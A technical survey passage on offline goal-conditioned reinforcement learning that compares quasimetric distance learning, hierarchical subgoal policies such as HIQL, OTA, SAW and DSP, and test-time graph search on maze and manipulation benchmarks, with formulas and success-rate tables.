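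The theorem requires the policy to succeed at short trips everywhere, including wherever a long trip might pass. This matters because a policy that acts at random ignores its goal and is therefore perfectly planning invariant. The theorem also assumes a correct distance. A policy that always minimizes a correct distance to its goal is optimal at any range, so the hard part is learning such a distance from nearby goals alone. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that planning invariance can look trivial, because the parts of a shortest path are themselves shortest paths.

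To measure how well real policies generalize, they use η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. They define a policy's reach as its success rate added up over all distances, and show that it is infinite once η is at least 0.5. A policy with infinite reach can still fail often at long distances. If a policy with η = 0.5 always succeeds at 10 meters, it succeeds only one time in eight at 80 meters. With η = 0.8, it succeeds about half the time.

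In a small navigation task, they estimated distances from short trajectories and then repeatedly replaced each d(s, g) with the smallest d(s, w) + d(w, g) until no distance changed. The resulting policy generalized almost perfectly to distant goals, and adding a planner didn't improve it. The procedure is close to a shortest-path search between all pairs of states, run before the agent acts.

With neural networks in place of a table, the best method used a quasimetric network and reached an η of about 0.8, while contrastive methods with a symmetric distance had an η close to 0.5. Methods with a higher η also tended to gain less from a planner, though the comparison covered only a handful. Myers and colleagues then trained a simulated ant on goals up to 10 meters away and tested it on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the type of network affected η, and no method kept its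 full success rate as the distance grew.

### Planning over learned keypoints

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the planner and uses the quasimetric to decide where to place the graph's nodes. Its method, ProQ, learns a distance with QRL's objective and places a few hundred keypoints in the encoder's latent space. Training minimizes the sum of 1/d over all pairs of keypoints, so they repel one another like electric charges and spread out along the corridors.

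Repulsion alone would also push keypoints through the walls, so ProQ trains a classifier to recognize valid states. The recordings contain only valid states, so ProQ creates invalid examples by blending two recorded states or extending the line between them past one end. In a maze, such points often lie inside a wall or outside the maze. When Kobanda and colleagues removed the classifier's penalty, many keypoints drifted out of the maze, and the planner could route the agent through them. LEAP's image planner had the same problem when it optimized pixels directly.

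When the agent acts, ProQ deletes edges longer than a cutoff, as SoRB does, and finds shortest paths with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. The agent then uses a policy trained on fairly short trips to head for the keypoint that gives the shortest total distance to the goal, counting both the distance from the agent to the keypoint and the remaining path.

Kobanda and colleagues tested ProQ only with the point agent. GCIVL in the table is a standard method without a quasimetric.

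| Maze and recordings | GCIVL | QRL | ProQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, navigate | 63 | 82 | 100 |
| Large, navigate | 45 | 86 | 99 |
| Giant, navigate | 0 | 68 | 92 |
| Giant, stitch | 0 | 50 | 99 |
| Teleport, navigate | 45 | 4 | 43 |
| Teleport, stitch | 44 | 9 | 35 |

QRL does far better than GCIVL in the giant maze without searching, and ProQ closes most of the remaining gap. The comparison doesn't show how much of ProQ's improvement comes from its planner, because ProQ also trains its policy differently. The point agent can move in any direction without learning to walk, so the results are also weak evidence about robots that are hard to control.

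### Splitting paths during training

Quasimetric networks enforce the triangle inequality by their design. It is also possible to use the inequality as an update rule for an ordinary network. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, start from the values V = γ^d, for which adding distances means multiplying values:

V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) · V(w, g).

This is the recursion behind sub-goal trees, applied during training instead of when the agent acts. If every split halves the trip, the value of a 1,024-step trip depends on a chain of 10 estimates, compared with about 1,000 when the network learns one step at a time.

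Like a search for shortest paths, the maximum selects whichever w has the most overestimated value. Park and colleagues therefore consider only states that lie between s and g on the same recorded trajectory. They also replace the maximum with a loss that penalizes an estimate more heavily for being below its target than above it. When they drew w at random from the whole dataset instead, success fell sharply. Under the restriction, no single update joins two trajectories, so stitching depends on the network giving similar values to similar states.

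Jeon and Lee make two changes in their method, DCRL. They always split at the midpoint, which removes the choice of w, and they train on short segments before the longer ones that contain them. An eight-step segment gives eight single steps, then four two-step segments, two four-step segments, and finally the whole segment. Single steps have a fixed value of γ.

Multiplying values this way yields only the length of the recorded route, which may be much longer than the shortest one. DCRL therefore adds a multistep update that uses goals from other trajectories. It raises V(s, g) toward γ^n times the value of the state n steps later in the recording. A pure multistep method with n = 25 needs a chain of 39 estimates for a 1,000-step trip, while DCRL's splitting needs 6.

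The table gives Jeon and Lee's success rates on five very long tasks. The Monte Carlo method learns directly from the recorded number of steps, as ViKiNG's distance network does. SHARSA is hierarchical, with one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them.

| Task | QRL | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL | DCRL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 | 93 | 42 |
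| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 0 | 47 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 0 | 37 | 51 | 87 | 55 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37 | 74 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

QRL almost never succeeds, although it is the only method whose network guarantees the triangle inequality. That guarantee is not enough when the network cannot learn accurate distances. In the humanoid maze, Transitive RL does no better than the Monte Carlo method, so its advantage there comes from avoiding long chains of one-step updates, not from splitting itself. Park and colleagues found that a multistep method could match Transitive RL if they tuned the number of steps, n, separately for each task.

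Jeon and Lee's ablations suggest that the order of training matters most. When they trained on long segments first, success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. Splitting at a random point instead of the midpoint made no difference. On ten shorter tasks, removing the multistep update lowered the average from 68% to 45%, and choosing w by a maximum lowered it to 62%. DCRL still performs worse than SHARSA on the cube tasks, which take fewer steps than crossing the giant maze, so length is evidently not the only thing that makes them hard.

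### Random outcomes

The teleport rows in ProQ's results point to a limit that all these training methods share. The recordings contain steps from the black holes to each of the three white holes, and QRL's constraint keeps all three distances at or below 1. A goal next to one white hole then seems immediately reachable from a black hole, even though the agent will come out there only a third of the time. DCRL has the same problem because it gives every recorded step a value of γ, however unlikely that step was.

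QRL's success rate with the navigate recordings falls from 86% in the large maze to 4% in the teleport maze, which is the same size. ProQ reaches 43% there with a distance trained in much the same way, so the distance may not account for all of QRL's failure. However, Kobanda and colleagues found that ProQ's keypoints spread out less evenly around the teleporters.

One remedy is a different distance. Myers and colleagues use the successor distance,

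d(s, g) = min over policies of log[ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ],

where p(g | s) is the discounted probability of being at g in the future after starting from s. *GTRL* (2026) notes that this kind of distance obeys the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random, and that a later method learns such distances from fixed recordings. However, it still combines risk and travel time in one number. An agent that reaches its goal in 10 steps half of the time, and otherwise never, still gets the same distance as one that always needs 79 steps.

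### Slopes instead of steps

Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, replace QRL's limit on recorded steps with a condition on the slope of the distance. If an agent can move in any direction at speed 1, then moving straight along the best route for a short time Δt reduces the remaining distance by exactly Δt. The distance to a fixed goal must therefore have a slope of 1 everywhere except at the goal:

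‖∇ₛ d(s, g)‖ = 1.

Physicists call this the Eikonal equation. Training still pushes distances up, but now needs only a collection of possible states and goals, with no recorded steps between them. Each sampled state constrains the distance in every direction, while a recorded step constrains it only in the direction the agent moved.

The equation suits the point agent well but the ant less well, because an ant cannot move sideways as easily as forwards and its motion changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Giammarino and Qureshi also argue that a quasimetric network's error can grow exponentially with the state's dimension. They therefore add a two-level version that applies the quasimetric only to the agent's coordinates in the maze. It chooses subgoals in those coordinates, and a separate policy with an ordinary value function controls the walking.

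| Maze and recordings | QRL | Eikonal | Eikonal, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, navigate | 69 | 82 | 73 |
| Point, teleport, navigate | 20 | 40 | 46 |
| Ant, giant, navigate | 0 | 8 | 59 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Ant, teleport, navigate | 32 | 45 | 49 |

In the giant point maze, the Eikonal agent touched a wall 18% of the time, compared with 60% for QRL. But the Eikonal agent also had a policy that proposes subgoals, which QRL lacked, so the slope condition may not explain the whole difference. For the ant, the large improvement came with the two-level version. In the teleport mazes, both Eikonal versions did better than QRL, although their theory assumes a deterministic environment.

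The equation fits object-handling tasks poorly because it assumes a smooth slope, and the distance can change suddenly when a gripper touches a cube. The two-level version moved a single cube successfully in 12% of attempts, compared with 11% for QRL and 31% for HIQL.

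## A network that proposes subgoals (HIQL and its successors, 2023–2026)

Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning (HIQL; Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), a baseline in several of the comparisons above, learns to choose subgoals during training instead of working them out while acting. It trains two policies from a single value function. The upper policy takes the current state and the final goal and outputs a subgoal k steps ahead. The lower policy takes the current state and that subgoal and outputs an action. Most later methods of this kind start from HIQL and fix one particular fault in it.

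### One value function, two policies

The value function learns from recorded steps. For a step from s to s' and a goal g, the error is

u = r(s, g) + γ V̄(s', g) - V(s, g),

where r is -1 until the agent reaches the goal and V̄ is a slowly changing copy of the value network. Training minimizes the average of the expectile loss,

L(u) = |τ - 1(u < 0)| · u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. HIQL sets τ to 0.7, so an error counts with weight 0.7 when the estimate is too low and 0.3 when it is too high.

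Suppose half of the recorded steps out of a state give a target of -20 and the other half give -40. A squared loss would produce the average, -30. The expectile loss with τ = 0.7 produces -26, because 0.7 × 6 equals 0.3 × 14, and with τ = 0.9 it would produce -22. This moves the estimate toward the best recorded step without requiring the network to estimate the value of an action missing from the data. However, the loss doesn't use actions, so it treats a lucky outcome the same as a good choice.

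Both policies learn by advantage-weighted regression, a form of imitation that gives more weight to recorded choices that raised the value. The upper policy maximizes the average of

exp( β [ V(s_{t+k}, g) - V(s_t, g) ] ) · log π_upper(s_{t+k} | s_t, g),

and the lower policy maximizes the average of

exp( β [ V(s_{t+1}, s_{t+k}) - V(s_t, s_{t+k}) ] ) · log π_lower(a_t | s_t, s_{t+k}).

The loss for each policy is the negative of this average. The upper policy thus learns to predict where a recorded agent was k steps later, and the lower policy learns which action took it there. In most of the original experiments, k was 25. The difference in square brackets is the advantage. With HIQL's β of 1, a recorded subgoal that raises the value by 2 gets a weight of 7.4, while one that lowers it by 1 gets 0.37.

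Only HIQL's lower policy has to be trained on recorded actions, so the rest can learn from recordings without them, such as video. Park and colleagues removed the actions from 75% of the trajectories in six tasks. Success in a large ant maze stayed at about 88%, and the biggest loss was 15 percentage points, in an even larger maze.

Like LEAP, HIQL expresses subgoals in a latent space, because whole images are hard to predict. The value network compresses the goal into a vector of 10 numbers, and the upper policy predicts that vector. Park and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, if the compressed goal is enough to compute the optimal values, it is also enough to choose the optimal actions. In practice they compress the goal together with the current state, which loses this guarantee but works better, perhaps because the lower policy mainly needs the subgoal's position relative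 to the agent.

At each step, the upper policy produces one subgoal in a single pass through the network, and the lower policy turns it into one action. The agent doesn't compare alternatives or consult the value function while acting, so HIQL uses subgoals without planning, although Opryshko and colleagues later added a graph search to it.

### Signal and noise

Both policies learn from the same imperfect value function, so it isn't obvious why two should do better than one. Park and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent on a line that can step left or right. The goal is T steps to the right, there is no discounting, and the true value of a state is the negative of its distance from the goal. Each learned value has an independent random error whose standard deviation is σ times that distance.

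With T = 100 and σ = 0.1, a single policy compares the states one step to either side, whose true values are -99 and -101. These values differ by 2, but the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 14, so the wrong state looks better 44% of the time, close to chance.

An upper policy with k = 10 compares the states 10 steps to either side, which have true values of -90 and -110. The noise is still about 14, but the signal is now 20, so the error rate falls to 8%. The lower policy compares values of -9 and -11 for a subgoal 10 steps away. The signal is 2 again, but the noise has shrunk to 1.4, so its error rate is also 8%.

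If p_upper and p_lower are the two error rates, the agent steps the wrong way with probability

p_lower + (1 - 2 p_lower) · p_upper,

an exact formula from *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. The factor 1 - 2 p_lower appears because two mistakes cancel. If the subgoal is in the wrong direction and the lower policy walks away from it, the agent gets closer to the goal.

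| Steps to the subgoal, k | Upper policy wrong | Lower policy wrong | Final step wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgoal | – | – | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 15% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 29% | 29% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 39% | 39% |

The original problem remains for the upper policy if subgoals are too close, and for the lower policy if they are too far away. The example probably overstates the benefit, because a real network makes similar errors on neighboring states, and these partly cancel when the states are compared. Still, Park and colleagues found the expected pattern in image-based mazes. For goals at least 50 steps away in unseen mazes, HIQL chose the correct action 60% of the time, compared with 48% for a single policy.

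In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) tested whether the clearer signal is the whole explanation. They trained a single policy but judged each recorded action by its advantage for reaching a subgoal proposed by an upper policy, rather than the distant goal. In a large ant maze, this raised success from 16% to 55%, while HIQL with uncompressed subgoals reached 90%.

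They attribute the remaining gap to the training examples. HIQL's lower policy trains on subgoals that the recorded agent reached a few steps later, so the recorded action was usually a good one for that subgoal. For a distant goal, or for a subgoal from the upper policy, good recorded actions are much rarer.

### HIQL's record

The original experiments compared HIQL with GC-IQL, which trains a single policy with the same kind of value function and weighted imitation. Scores are success rates, except in the kitchen and CALVIN tasks, where they are the percentage of four subtasks completed. Scores given as ranges cover two datasets.

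| Task | GC-IQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 51–57 | 86–88 |
| Ant, maze twice as large | 22–30 | 39–53 |
| Kitchen, robot arm | 39–51 | 65–68 |
| CALVIN, robot arm | 8 | 44 |
| Unseen mazes, images | 50–60 | 65–78 |
| Roboverse, robot arm, images | 31 | 62 |

The CALVIN score had a standard deviation of 40 points across training runs. In the medium ant mazes, HIQL scored 84% to 87%, while Trajectory Transformer, a network that models whole trajectories, scored 93% to 100%.

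On OGBench, HIQL was the best of the six original methods in most of the ant and humanoid mazes, but it had little success in the giant maze when trained on the short recordings of the stitch datasets. There the point reached the goal in 0% of attempts and the humanoid in 3%, about as badly as the ant. In the task of moving a single cube, HIQL scored 89% from images but only 15% from numerical states, where GCIQL scored 68%. Zhou and Kao found that methods with an expectile loss are very sensitive to their training settings on the numerical version, so the low score may be weak evidence about hierarchies.

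### A value function that takes longer steps

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of HIQL's two policies caused its failures. They kept the lower policy and replaced the upper one with an oracle whose subgoal was always the center of the next maze cell on the shortest route. Across eight difficult mazes, many of which HIQL solved less than 20% of the time, success rose to around 90%. The lower policy could evidently reach good subgoals, and HIQL failed because the upper policy chose bad ones.

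They traced the bad subgoals to the value function. Along an expert's route, the state k steps ahead should always have a higher value than the current one. HIQL's values followed this order near the goal but often reversed it farther away. When the order is reversed, the advantage has the wrong sign, and training gives a subgoal on the best route less weight than one that makes no progress.

OTA trains a separate value function for the upper policy. Each update spans n recorded steps, from s_t to s_{t+n}, and gives a reward of -1 for the whole span instead of for each step. For the humanoid, n is 20, the subgoal distance k is 100 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.995. On a 2,000-step journey, a subgoal 100 steps closer to the goal raises the true value by only 0.006 under HIQL's step-by-step discounting. OTA treats the journey as 100 long steps, so the same subgoal raises the value by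 3.1.

| Maze and recordings | HIQL | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, stitch | 0 | 52 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 2 | 37 |
| Ant, large, explore | 4 | 75 |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 3 | 79 |
| Humanoid, giant, navigate | 12 | 92 |

Weaker discounting alone does not produce these gains. When Ahn and colleagues raised HIQL's discount factor to γ^(1/n), which discounts n steps as much as OTA discounts one long step, its success rate in the giant ant maze with stitch recordings was 0%. OTA also shortens the chain of updates, so fewer estimates depend on other estimates.

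Better ordering doesn't fully explain the result either. In the same maze, HIQL ordered 91% of the pairs correctly and OTA 94%, but HIQL's success rate was 2% and OTA's was 37%. The remaining errors may fall in places that matter more, such as junctions. Part of the gap may also come from tuning, because Ahn and colleagues tuned OTA separately for each task, while the HIQL scores come from the benchmark's own runs. OTA acts exactly as HIQL does, generating one subgoal in one pass without comparing alternatives.

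### Training on subgoals without generating them

Zhou and Kao found that HIQL learned nothing useful in the giant humanoid maze when its upper policy had to predict full states, but that compressed subgoals limited how well a lower policy could perform. Their method, Subgoal Advantage-Weighted Policy Bootstrapping (SAW), avoids both problems by never predicting a subgoal.

SAW first trains a policy π_sub for short trips, much like HIQL's lower policy. It then trains a single policy π for all distances. For each recorded state s and distant goal g, it takes a subgoal w from later in the same recording and maximizes the average of

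exp( α A(s, a, g) ) · log π(a | s, g) - exp( β A(s, w, g) ) · KL( π(· | s, g) ‖ π_sub(· | s, w) ).

Here A(s, w, g) is V(w, g) - V(s, g), the progress that w makes toward the goal, and A(s, a, g) is the advantage of the recorded action. The first term is ordinary weighted imitation, which distinguishes less between actions as the goal gets further away. The second term penalizes π for choosing different actions for the distant goal than π_sub chooses for w, and the penalty is larger when w makes more progress. For distant goals, π therefore learns mostly from the second term.

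SAW's policy learns to act for the final goal as it would for a good subgoal on the way, which is close to what Myers and colleagues call planning invariance. When the agent acts, SAW runs one network with the final goal as input, without sampling or comparing subgoals.

In the giant mazes with navigate recordings, SAW succeeded 68% of the time with the point agent, 73% with the ant and 35% with the humanoid, compared with 46%, 65% and 12% for HIQL. In the two smaller mazes, SAW did about as well as HIQL with the humanoid. In a task with a drawer, a window and buttons, SAW scored 63% and HIQL 38%. On the single-cube task with numerical observations, SAW reached 72%, but only after Zhou and Kao changed the value function's settings. With the standard τ of 0.7, it scored 32%.

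### Two good routes

HIQL can propose bad subgoals even with an accurate value function, because its upper policy outputs a Gaussian, which has a single peak. *NFTR* (Bao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) proves that with advantage-weighted regression, the best center for this Gaussian is the weighted average of the recorded subgoals.

Suppose the agent can pass a wall on either side, and the recordings contain equally good subgoals at (10, 5) and (10, -5). Their average is (10, 0), which is inside the wall. If the first subgoal has three times the weight of the second, the average moves to (10, 2.5), which may still be inside the wall. HIQL averages latent vectors rather than coordinates, but the average of good subgoals can still be one the agent can't reach.

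NFTR replaces the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise into a subgoal through a series of reversible steps. The flow can place separate peaks on the two sides of the wall. Because every step is reversible, the network can also compute the exact probability of any recorded subgoal:

log p(z) = log N(f(z)) + log |det ∂f/∂z|.

Here f maps a subgoal z back to noise, N is the Gaussian density, and the determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space. HIQL's weighted loss needs only this log-probability, so the rest of the training can stay the same.

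NFTR also tries to reduce the weight of subgoals that recorded agents reached by luck. It trains a separate distance d that always satisfies the triangle inequality and measures the detour through a subgoal w:

Δ = d(s, w) + d(w, g) - d(s, g).

It then multiplies the subgoal's usual weight by exp(-κΔ). With κ = 1, a detour of Δ = 1 cuts the weight to 37% of its usual value. The table shows what each part added in the teleport mazes, averaged over two tasks with the point agent and two with the ant.

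| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, usual weights | 27.2% |
| Flow, usual weights | 44.5% |
| Flow, detour penalty with an untrained distance | 45.9% |
| Flow, detour penalty with a trained distance | 47.9% |

The flow accounts for most of the improvement. Even a distance network with random weights produced part of the small remaining gain, so the evidence that the penalty detects lucky transitions is weak. In one of the four tasks, Bao and colleagues chose κ = 0 for the full method, which turns the penalty off.

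In a medium point maze with stitch recordings and no teleporters, the flow alone raised success from 70% to 97%. Using a flow for the lower policy as well worsened the teleport results by 3 to 8 points. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that OTA does better in the giant ant maze with stitch recordings and in the humanoid mazes.

NFTR draws a single random subgoal, rather than choosing among several, and follows it for k steps or until the agent reaches it. Keeping the subgoal for a while should also stop the agent from switching between the two sides of a wall with every new draw.

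### Subgoals without value estimates

OTA makes the upper policy's value estimates more accurate. Diffusion subgoal planning (DSP) drops these estimates and uses a value function only to train the lower policy.

The upper network learns to move a random vector w⁰ in small steps until it becomes a realistic subgoal. For each training example, the method takes a recorded subgoal w¹, picks a point on the straight line from w⁰ to w¹, and trains the network to output the direction w¹ - w⁰ at that point. It hides the final goal in some of the examples. The same network therefore learns where recorded agents go next in general, and where they go next when g is their goal. When the agent acts, the network follows the direction

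v = v(no goal) + ω [ v(g) - v(no goal) ].

In theory, the method draws a subgoal w with probability proportional to p(w | s) · Q(s, w, g)^ω, where Q measures how well the recorded behavior gets to goal g by way of w. With ω = 1, this imitates the recordings for g, and a larger ω exaggerates whatever distinguishes them from other recordings. If two subgoals are equally common but have Q values of 0.6 and 0.2, the method picks the better one 75% of the time with ω = 1 and 96% of the time with ω = 3.

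Too much guidance pushes the subgoals away from the recorded data. The table shows the effect for the ant in the giant maze. A subgoal counts as reached only if it is also a valid state.

| ω | Subgoals reached | Success at the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 46% |
| 3 | 62% | 69% |
| 5 | 52% | 56% |
| 10 | 41% | 27% |

The next table compares success rates in the giant mazes with navigate recordings. The HIQL scores are the benchmark's official ones, because the DSP paper's reruns scored much lower (5% for both the point and the humanoid). The other scores come from each method's own paper.

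| Body | HIQL | SAW | DSP | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 46 | 68 | 43 | 72 |
| Ant | 65 | 73 | 69 | 77 |
| Humanoid | 12 | 35 | 66 | 92 |

OTA scores highest in all three rows, so noisy values can still be used if training can make them more accurate. DSP does better on some tasks that need a sequence of different actions. It scored 63% on the task with a drawer, a window and buttons, while OTA scored 23% in the same set of runs.

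DSP generates a single new subgoal before every action rather than ranking several candidates. In the giant ant maze, the ant failed to reach 38% of the subgoals even with the best setting. Unlike the method of Haramati and colleagues, DSP has no check that could reject such subgoals in advance.

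## Adding a planner to a frozen policy (Test-Time Graph Search, 2025–2026)

Most of the planners described so far, such as ProQ, came with their own training method, which makes it hard to tell how much the planning contributes. Test-Time Graph Search (TTGS) adds a graph search to a trained goal-conditioned agent without changing its networks. Opryshko and colleagues developed it to challenge the assumption that long-distance planning needs specialized training. Running the same agent with and without the search is also a controlled test of what the search adds. In the hardest mazes, TTGS often raises the success rate from near zero to around 80%, but it barely helps on tasks where a robot arm handles objects.

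### From values to a route

The method has five steps:

1. Pick 4,000 states at random from the recordings, which is 0.4% of a typical OGBench dataset.
2. Use the agent's value function to estimate the distance for every ordered pair of these states, about 16 million in all.
3. Add a heavy penalty to every edge of length τ or more.
4. At the start of an episode, find the stored state closest to the agent and the one closest to the goal, and run Dijkstra's algorithm between them.
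5. Before every action, give the policy the farthest state on this route that is ahead of the agent and within T steps of it.

Suppose T is 48 and the next states on the route are an estimated 10, 22, 35, 47 and 60 steps away. The policy heads for the fourth, the farthest one within T. After 15 steps, the fifth is also within range and becomes the subgoal. If no state is within range, the policy receives the next one on the route. Once the final goal is within range, the policy receives that instead. When Opryshko and colleagues always gave the policy the next state on the route, it succeeded less often, especially in the giant point maze. They suspect that very close subgoals control the policy too tightly.

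Building the graph takes about 35 seconds, or 100 seconds for image observations, and the same graph works for every goal in the maze. The search takes about a second per episode. SoRB replans after every action, while TTGS normally keeps its first route. Replanning whenever the agent strayed too far from its subgoal made little difference for the point and the ant in the giant mazes. With the humanoid and stitch recordings, it lowered success from 78% to 33%, perhaps because the agent kept switching between routes.

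Larger graphs worked better. In the giant mazes with stitch recordings, a graph of 125 states gave HIQL a success rate of 29% with the ant and 10% with the humanoid. With 1,000 states the rates were 54% and 60%, and with 4,000 both were about 77%. SoRB performed as well with 100 states as with 1,000, but its goals were at most 20 steps away. Choosing the states by clustering instead of at random took more than ten minutes and gave no clear improvement.

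### The penalty on long hops

A planner that simply adds up distances may choose long hops, which the policy can't manage. TTGS therefore turns the length x of an edge into a cost:

cost(x) = x if x < τ, and x · 1000^(x/τ) if x ≥ τ.

The table shows some costs for τ = 20.

| Route | Estimated length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops of 19 | 38 | 38 |
| One hop of 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| One hop of 30 | 30 | about 950,000 |
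| Two hops of 30 | 60 | about 1.9 million |
| One hop of 60 | 60 | 60 billion |

The planner would choose a single 20-step hop over a chain of short hops only if the chain were more than 20,000 steps long. It therefore uses only short hops whenever they connect the start to the goal. If they leave a gap, it crosses at the narrowest point, because each extra step in a long hop is heavily penalized.

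SoRB deletes long edges instead. This gives the same route when a chain of short hops exists, but no route when there is a gap. Opryshko and colleagues tested both rules with HIQL in the giant mazes.

| Body and recordings | Success with penalty | Success with deletion | Episodes with no route after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, stitch | 81 | 66 | 25% |
| Ant, navigate | 66 | 67 | 11% |
| Ant, stitch | 79 | 2 | 99% |
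| Humanoid, navigate | 85 | 57 | 47% |
| Humanoid, stitch | 78 | 14 | 84% |

Test-Time Graph Search attributes the missing routes to noise in the value function. If the only edge joining two recordings has an estimated length just above τ, deleting it leaves no route between them. Penalizing the edge instead keeps it available as a last resort.

Neither rule removes wormholes, because these false shortcuts have short estimated lengths. At the error rate assumed in the SoRB example, a graph of 4,000 states would contain about 16,000 of them. TTGS could hardly achieve its success rates with that many, so these value functions must make such errors much less often.

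### The same policy with and without search

Opryshko and colleagues tested five base learners: HIQL, GCIQL, QRL, SAW and OTA. Each dataset has five tasks, and they ran each task 50 times for each of eight training seeds, so every score is an average over 2,000 attempts. The planner's 4,000 states come from the agent's training recordings, so the planner uses no new information about the maze. The table gives success rates in the giant mazes, first for the policy alone and then with search.

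| Body and recordings | HIQL | GCIQL | QRL | SAW | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 43.0 → 70.9 | 0.0 → 91.9 | 65.3 → 88.1 | 68.5 → 94.8 | 67.2 → 73.6 |
| Point, stitch | 0.0 → 80.9 | 0.0 → 98.0 | 55.3 → 93.2 | 6.8 → 82.3 | 42.9 → 86.8 |
| Ant, navigate | 65.0 → 65.8 | 0.4 → 5.4 | 11.8 → 10.8 | 68.5 → 71.0 | 67.4 → 68.5 |
| Ant, stitch | 1.4 → 78.6 | 0.0 → 32.7 | 2.0 → 52.2 | 0.0 → 36.8 | 35.2 → 71.0 |
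| Humanoid, navigate | 16.0 → 85.3 | 0.7 → 0.5 | 1.1 → 1.0 | 40.4 → 79.0 | 89.1 → 92.8 |
| Humanoid, stitch | 4.4 → 78.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 4.1 | 0.0 → 79.8 | 81.6 → 88.8 |

GCIQL's point agent nearly always crosses the giant maze with search, but never without it. Its policy can already handle each short trip, and search can find the route using its value function. HIQL also gains a great deal, even though it already has an upper policy that chooses subgoals. This fits Ahn and colleagues' oracle experiment, in which HIQL's lower policy did well when given good subgoals. In the humanoid mazes, OTA has less to gain because it was trained to choose better subgoals, and GCIQL gains nothing because its policy is unreliable even over short distances.

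With the ant and navigate recordings, search adds at most 5 points for any of the five agents. The maze layout can't be the reason, because HIQL with search reaches 78.6% in the same maze after training on stitch recordings. Opryshko and colleagues examined failed runs across the mazes and found that the planned route was usually sound, but the policy had got stuck or overshot near a subgoal.

The settings τ and T matter a lot for some agents. The next table shows results for HIQL with search in the giant mazes with stitch recordings.

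| τ | T | Point | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 52.2 |
| 24 | 24 | 57.2 | 40.9 | 65.5 |
| 24 | 48 | 80.9 | 19.0 | 78.1 |
| 24 | 96 | 62.6 | 2.2 | 79.8 |
| 48 | 96 | 52.0 | 1.1 | 76.8 |

For most agents, Opryshko and colleagues tried one or two settings per dataset, inspected the routes, ran a single seed, and kept the setting that worked best. This selection may inflate some of the scores, but it can't explain SAW's gains, because SAW used τ = 24 and T = 48 on every dataset. Scores also vary between experiments. With those settings, HIQL's ant scored 19% in the table above and 48% in a later comparison. Opryshko and colleagues attribute some of the variation between their tables to the benchmark's random start and goal positions.

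HIQL's result in the large ant maze with explore recordings is the least certain. Search raised the average from 2.4% to 26.6%, but the standard deviation across seeds was 34 points, so some agents must have gained a lot and others almost nothing. The average was 53% when the planner deleted long edges and 50% when it replanned, but neither change can explain much of the increase. Deletion never left an episode without a route, so the agent should have followed nearly the same routes with or without deletion, and it replanned in only 7% of episodes. Another run with the original settings averaged 60%. SAW's gain on this dataset is much clearer, from 1.9% to 91.8% with a standard deviation of under 5 points.

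*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* also uses extra computation once the goal is known, but to train the policy further on recorded experience related to that goal. This also improves performance, but it changes the policy, so the results don't measure what search alone contributes.

### Why quasimetric agents gain

QRL's distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so under them no route can be shorter than a single hop from start to goal. With the penalty and τ = 20, two hops of 15 still total 30, but one hop of 30 counts as about 950,000. The penalty is meant to break the triangle inequality, so that the planner looks for the shortest route made of hops the policy can manage, even if a more direct route has a shorter estimated length.

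Search helps QRL because its policy is not planning invariant and does better on short trips than on long ones. In the giant point maze with stitch recordings, search raised QRL's success rate from 55.3% to 93.2%.

QRL is also the clearest exception to the paper's claim that TTGS typically does no harm where it can't help. In the medium ant maze with stitch recordings, search lowered QRL's success from 62.0% to 40.1%. The standard deviation was about 9 points for each figure, so chance is an unlikely explanation. QRL trains only on random goals from the whole dataset, most of which are far away, so nearby subgoals may be less familiar to it. But search doubled QRL's success in the large version of the same maze, so this can't be the whole explanation.

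HIQL and GCIQL don't enforce the triangle inequality, but their violations average only a few steps over distances below τ. The penalty keeps the planner within that range where possible. QRL's average violation was at most 0.002 steps at any range, presumably because of rounding.

Consistent distances alone do not ensure that search works well. In the giant humanoid maze with the stitch dataset, QRL's distances satisfied the triangle inequality almost perfectly, but search raised its success rate to only 4.1%. HIQL's distances violated the inequality more often, yet search raised its success rate to 78.1%.

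### Straight-line distance

TTGS can use any distance estimate. Opryshko and colleagues replaced HIQL's learned distance with the straight-line distance between body positions, divided by the average length of a step in the recordings. This estimate ignores walls and the agent's joint positions. The table shows the results in the giant mazes.

| Body and recordings | HIQL alone | Search with learned distance | Search with straight-line distance |
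|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 43.0 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| Point, stitch | 0.0 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| Ant, navigate | 65.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |
| Ant, stitch | 1.4 | 78.6 | 60.2 |
| Humanoid, navigate | 16.0 | 85.3 | 74.2 |
| Humanoid, stitch | 4.4 | 78.1 | 72.6 |

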